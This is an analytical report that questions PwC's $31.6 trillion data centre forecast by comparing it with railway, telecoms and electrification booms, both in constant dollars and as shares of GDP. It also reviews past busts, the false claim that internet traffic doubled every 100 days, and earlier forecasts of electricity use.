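### PwC's figures for railways and the internet

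PwC estimates that British and American railway construction from 1840 to 1900 cost about $0.72 trillion in 2025 dollars, and that the internet build-out from 1996 to 2001 cost about $3.29 trillion. Its method note gives no figure for electrification, so readers cannot check that comparison. PwC calls its forecast "orders of magnitude larger" than the earlier sums. The $31.6 trillion is 44 times the railway figure but only 9.6 times the internet figure, which is slightly less than one order of magnitude (a factor of ten).

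The totals cover periods of very different length. The table divides each by its number of years (author's calculations).

| | Years | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, UK and US | 61 | $0.72 trillion | $12 billion |
| Internet build-out | 6 | $3.29 trillion | $548 billion |
| Data centres, world | 25 | $31.6 trillion | $1,264 billion |
| Data centres, US only | 25 | $15.1 trillion | $604 billion |

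The world's data centres would cost a little over twice as much per year as the internet build-out did. But PwC took the internet figure largely from American data, so the US forecast is the fairer comparison, and it is only 10% higher than the internet figure.

PwC also compares spending on first building older networks with spending on both building data centres and repeatedly re-equipping them. By a rough estimate from its published figures, more than half of the $31.6 trillion pays for replacing equipment (author's calculation). Railway companies also had to replace rails and locomotives, but much less often.

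PwC's internet figure looks too high. The *2020 Broadband Capex Report* (2021) from USTelecom, a trade association that PwC names as a source, lists the yearly capex of the main American telephone, mobile and cable companies. From 1996 to 2001 they spent $513 billion in the dollars of the day, or about $1 trillion in 2025 dollars (author's calculation). PwC's figure is more than three times the adjusted total.

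One possible explanation is that PwC mislabelled the period. USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025) says the industry invested $2.2 trillion from 1996 to 2024. Converting each year's spending to 2025 dollars gives a total of roughly $3.4 trillion (author's calculation), close to PwC's number. PwC may have added up most of the series and given it the dates of the boom. PwC also used Federal Reserve research, which may cover other kinds of spending.

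A comparison with GDP also suggests an error. Spending $3.29 trillion in six years would have taken about 3% of US output at the time (author's calculation), while Wachter and Wachter estimate that the telecoms boom took about 1.5% even at its peak. If $1 trillion is correct, PwC's forecast is about 32 times the cost of the internet build-out, and the error made PwC's claim look weaker.

### Spending as a share of the economy

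PwC converted past spending to 2025 dollars using US consumer prices. This shows what the money would buy today, but not what share of a country's income it took. The American economy was much smaller in 1870 than it is now, so a railway programme that looks small in 2025 dollars could have taken up a large share of the country's resources.

Van Nieuwerburgh compares American booms by their average share of GDP. The last column below shows what each share would amount to from 2026 to 2050 if US GDP, which was $30.5 trillion in 2025, grew 2% a year after inflation. That is the historical trend rate in the *Annual Economic Report 2026* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The last column and PwC's percentage are the author's calculations.

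| Boom | Period | Average share of US GDP | Same share, 2026–2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% | $23.9 trillion |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% | $11.0 trillion |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% | $15.9 trillion |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% | $8.0 trillion |
| AI, Van Nieuwerburgh | 2025–2032 | 2.8% | $27.9 trillion |
| Data centres, PwC | 2026–2050 | 1.5% | $15.1 trillion |

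By this measure, PwC's forecast for the United States is well below the railway boom and close to the interstate highways. Even if the American economy did not grow at all before 2050, the forecast spending would be 2.0% of GDP, still below the railways. The forecast is larger than electrification and telecoms, but not vastly larger.

Van Nieuwerburgh's 2.8% is nearly twice PwC's share. The different periods explain almost none of this gap, because the spending PwC projects grows at about the same pace as the economy. If the United States receives 48% of PwC's world total in each year, PwC's share for 2026 to 2032 is also about 1.5% (author's calculation).

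The two forecasts differ because Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 trillion covers every announced and planned American project, which is far more construction than PwC expects. He treats inflation inconsistently, pricing the data centres at current costs but dividing by a GDP that grows 5% a year, including inflation. With 2% real growth, the spending would be an even higher share of GDP, about 3.1% (author's calculation).

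Averages also hide the peaks, when investors are most likely to overbuild. American railway investment peaked at 6% of GDP, according to Roberts in the political site Left Horizons. In Wachter and Wachter's data, five companies' AI capex rose from 1.2% of US GDP in 2025, just below the telecoms peak, to 2.4% in 2026. Those companies also build abroad, so the percentages overstate what they spend in the United States. Even so, AI investment has probably already passed the telecoms peak as a share of GDP, and PwC's average for the next 25 years implies that American spending will settle well below its current share.

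### The railway and telecoms busts

British investment rose from 5% to 13% of GDP between 1844 and 1847 as businesses rushed to build railways, according to *Revolutionary road*, an article on past bubbles. Investment then fell by half, and unemployment doubled.

Before the American railway bust of 1873, Jay Cooke & Co., a leading bank, agreed to finance the Northern Pacific Railway's line to the Oregon coast. The first transcontinental line was already open, and investors began to worry about overcapacity and distrust railway securities. Northern Pacific's bonds fell in price, and Cooke's bank failed in September 1873. Roberts describes this failure as the trigger for that year's panic.

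In the telecoms boom, network companies spent more than $100 billion on fibre-optic cable across the United States from 1998 to 2000, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). They expected internet traffic to grow explosively. When it grew more slowly than that, telecoms became the hardest-hit industry of the dot-com bust. Capex fell 52%, from $118.1 billion in 2000 to $57.0 billion in 2003, according to USTelecom.

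The damage past busts did to the wider economy depended on who had put up the money. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* argues that the dot-com bust did limited harm because many individual investors each lost a little. In the British railway bust of the 1860s, the losses fell on banks, which then cut their lending and made the downturn worse. The Economist scored ten historical bubbles on measures such as the amount invested, how long the assets lasted and who owned them. By this "rough-and-ready reckoning", an AI bust would be worse than any of them except three 19th-century railway busts.

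AI has both kinds of investor. Shareholders in very profitable companies have paid for much of the equipment, and they could absorb large losses without any bank failing. But direct lending funds, which dominate private credit, have quadrupled their lending to AI and IT companies in five years, according to the BIS. It warns that banks' exposure to private credit funds is growing and hard to see, so an AI bust could hurt banks too, as the railway bust of the 1860s did.

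BIS sees a common pattern in the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania, the electrification boom of the late 1920s and the dot-com boom. Each began with a real technological breakthrough, attracted more capital than the returns could justify and ended in a recession. These examples can't show how likely a bust is, because they became famous for ending badly. The list leaves out the interstate highways, which took a larger share of GDP than telecoms did. Governments paid for most of the highways and didn't need to earn a profit.

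A BIS working paper, *The AI investment race* (2026), offers a reason to expect overbuilding even if every company plans carefully. In its model, companies compete for a few dominant positions. Some of each company's investment only takes customers from rivals, so the industry spends too much. The model estimates AI investment at about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times if demand responds less to price. If the lower figure applied to the roughly $4.75 trillion PwC forecasts for 2026 to 2030, about $1.6 trillion would be excess (author's calculation).

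Much of that result comes from the assumption that a few companies will take most of the market. If customers keep spreading their work among many suppliers, the suppliers have less reason to race and will waste less. Cloud computing has supported several large, profitable companies for years, which is some evidence against the assumption.

### What would be left after an AI bust

Railway and telecoms investors lost money, but the public continued to benefit from the networks. *Revolutionary road* notes that the mania of the 1840s produced the backbone of England's railways, although profits were slow to come. By contrast, it says, much of the investment by Japanese electronics companies in the 1980s proved useless.

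An AI bust would leave less behind than the railway mania did, because about two-thirds of the spending on a campus like the one Van Nieuwerburgh priced goes to short-lived equipment. A company that bought unused fibre in 2002 could wait five years for customers, but AI chips left unused for that long would lose most of their useful life.

A later bust would leave less of lasting value, because PwC expects buildings to take a shrinking share of the spending. The buildings may also lose value. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that phones, vehicles and factories could take over some of the computing now done in large data centres.

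Lenders would also recover less because AI hardware has few other uses, so several owners forced to sell at once would find few buyers outside the industry. In the working paper's model, losses from these forced sales grow with the amount of debt.

But a surplus of chips should also disappear faster than a surplus of fibre. Suppose data centres have 150 MW of working equipment and customers need only 100 MW. If owners retire 30 MW a year and buy nothing, the surplus is gone in 20 months, even with no growth in demand (author's calculation with invented numbers). Chip orders would collapse in the meantime and then recover quickly. For chipmakers, an AI bust could therefore be deeper and shorter than the telecoms bust, unless owners kept their old chips running for much longer.

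This difference matters more for the timing of the spending PwC forecasts than for the total. A two-year collapse followed by a full recovery would reduce the $31.6 trillion by perhaps $2 trillion, but a permanent fall to a lower level, as happened in telecoms, would reduce it by far more.

### Telecoms spending after the bust

PwC argues that past networks needed most of their capital at the start, while AI will need more and more. Telecoms fits neither description very well. In 2025 dollars, American telecoms companies' capex peaked at about $220 billion in 2000, fell to about $100 billion in 2003 and stayed between $95 billion and $115 billion a year through 2020 (author's calculations from USTelecom's figures). The companies kept spending heavily after the bust because they had to replace old equipment and build mobile and faster broadband networks.

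Internet traffic grew enormously over those years, but the companies carried it on a flat budget because each new generation of equipment could carry more data for the same money. PwC assumes data centre spending will not stay flat in this way, because customers will use the extra computation that better equipment provides and still want more megawatts.

PwC's forecast keeps data centre spending at about the same share of world GDP until 2050. A similar assumption in 2000 would have led to a large overestimate of American telecoms investment. Capital spending was then about 1.15% of GDP. At that share, it would have been $336 billion in 2024, but USTelecom reports $89.6 billion. Using the lower share of 1996, before most of the boom, would still have given $199 billion, more than twice the actual figure (author's calculations).

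If PwC's forecast were wrong in a similar way, and data centre spending peaked at $1.05 trillion in 2027 and then stayed at half that level, the total through 2050 would be about $14 trillion (author's calculation), well below PwC's slower-adoption scenario.

There are good reasons to think AI spending will hold up better. Chips age faster than cables, so owners could keep spending that low only by letting capacity shrink or by finding much cheaper chips. The telecoms figures also leave out investment that moved to cloud companies, which built their own cables and data centres and now have many times the capex of the broadband industry. Total spending on digital infrastructure grew, but a forecast made in 2000 would have been wrong about which companies would do the spending.

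### The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days

Telecoms companies overbuilt partly because they believed a false statistic. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce published a white paper repeating an estimate by UUNET, one of the largest internet network companies, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T, investigated the claim for years. His *historical query concerning the Internet bubble* (2010) traces how the claim passed from a UUNET executive through another company's white paper to the government.

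Doubling every 100 days means growing about 12.5-fold in a year. Odlyzko found in *Internet growth* that American backbone traffic was in fact roughly doubling each year, with growth possibly ranging from 70% to 150%. After three years, a network planned for 100-day doubling would have been nearly 250 times too large (author's calculation).

Simple arithmetic could have shown that internet traffic was not doubling every three months. At the end of 1994 the backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month. If traffic had doubled every three months for the next six years, it would have reached about 240 million terabytes a month. With 500 million users, each user would have had to transfer 1.5 million bits per second around the clock, when most people connected through modems that could send 28,000 bits per second.

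The claim survived because internet traffic had doubled every three or four months for a short time in 1995 and 1996, and people kept repeating the figure after growth slowed. People also confused network capacity with traffic. Odlyzko found that from 1997 to 2001 UUNET's executives were mostly describing the capacity of their own network, not how much of it customers used. In late 2000, the head of Level 3, a fibre company, was still telling analysts that such growth proved the supply of fibre could not meet demand.

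Many telecoms companies failed even though traffic was doubling every year. The growth of AI revenue and cloud sales in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that companies are building the right amount. Whether they are depends on how that growth compares with the growth they have planned for.

Odlyzko also studied an internet link between Switzerland and the United States that served universities. Its operator tripled the capacity in December 1998, when the link was badly congested. Traffic rose faster for a short while and then returned to its usual growth of about 88% a year. Further large increases in capacity in 2000 had little effect on traffic. Capacity grew by 165% a year over the whole period, so the link became steadily emptier. PwC's forecast depends on extra capacity creating its own demand, which did not happen here, although one academic link is a small sample.

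PwC's central scenario avoids one of the mistakes of the 1990s because it does not extend the growth of 2025 and 2026 into the future. Its faster-adoption scenario comes closer to that mistake because it applies one leading country's growth rate to the whole world.

### Forecasts of electricity use

In May 1999 Mark Mills, an energy consultant, estimated that computers and related equipment used 13% of American electricity and predicted that the share would reach half within ten years. Forbes magazine published a version of the argument. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’*, calculated that the share was about 3%, even counting the electricity used to make the equipment.

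Mills assumed, for instance, that a personal computer and its monitor drew 1,000 watts, but measurements showed 150 to 200. National statistics did not fit his argument either, since electricity sales grew 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 but only 2.1% a year after that, as the internet was spreading. Mills wrote his report for an offshoot of a coal industry association, which had a reason to want high forecasts.

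By 2010, data centres used about 2% of American electricity, according to a presentation by NASEO, an association of state energy officials. That excludes the home and office computers that Mills also counted, but even with them, the digital economy used nowhere near half of the country's electricity.

Since then, simple extrapolation would have produced errors in both directions. *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (Koomey, 2026) estimates that data centres used about 2% of American electricity in 2020, the same share as in 2010, and 4.4% in 2023. During the 2010s, more efficient equipment offset a huge increase in computing, so a 2010 forecast that electricity use would rise with computation would have been far too high by 2020. If a forecaster had then assumed that the share would stay flat, the forecast for 2023 would have been less than half the actual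 share.

PwC's forecast depends on which of these periods is the better guide to the next 25 years. If efficiency gains again offset most of the growth in computing, the world will need far fewer megawatts than Oxford Economics expects. The rise since 2020 supports PwC's forecast, but it covers only a few years, and the flat period before it lasted ten years.

Koomey warns that analysts have overestimated the energy use of information technology for decades, and that developers may be inflating current forecasts by requesting several grid connections for one project. Recent forecasts of AI spending, however, have been too low, and both Bain and the largest cloud companies raised theirs sharply in 2026.
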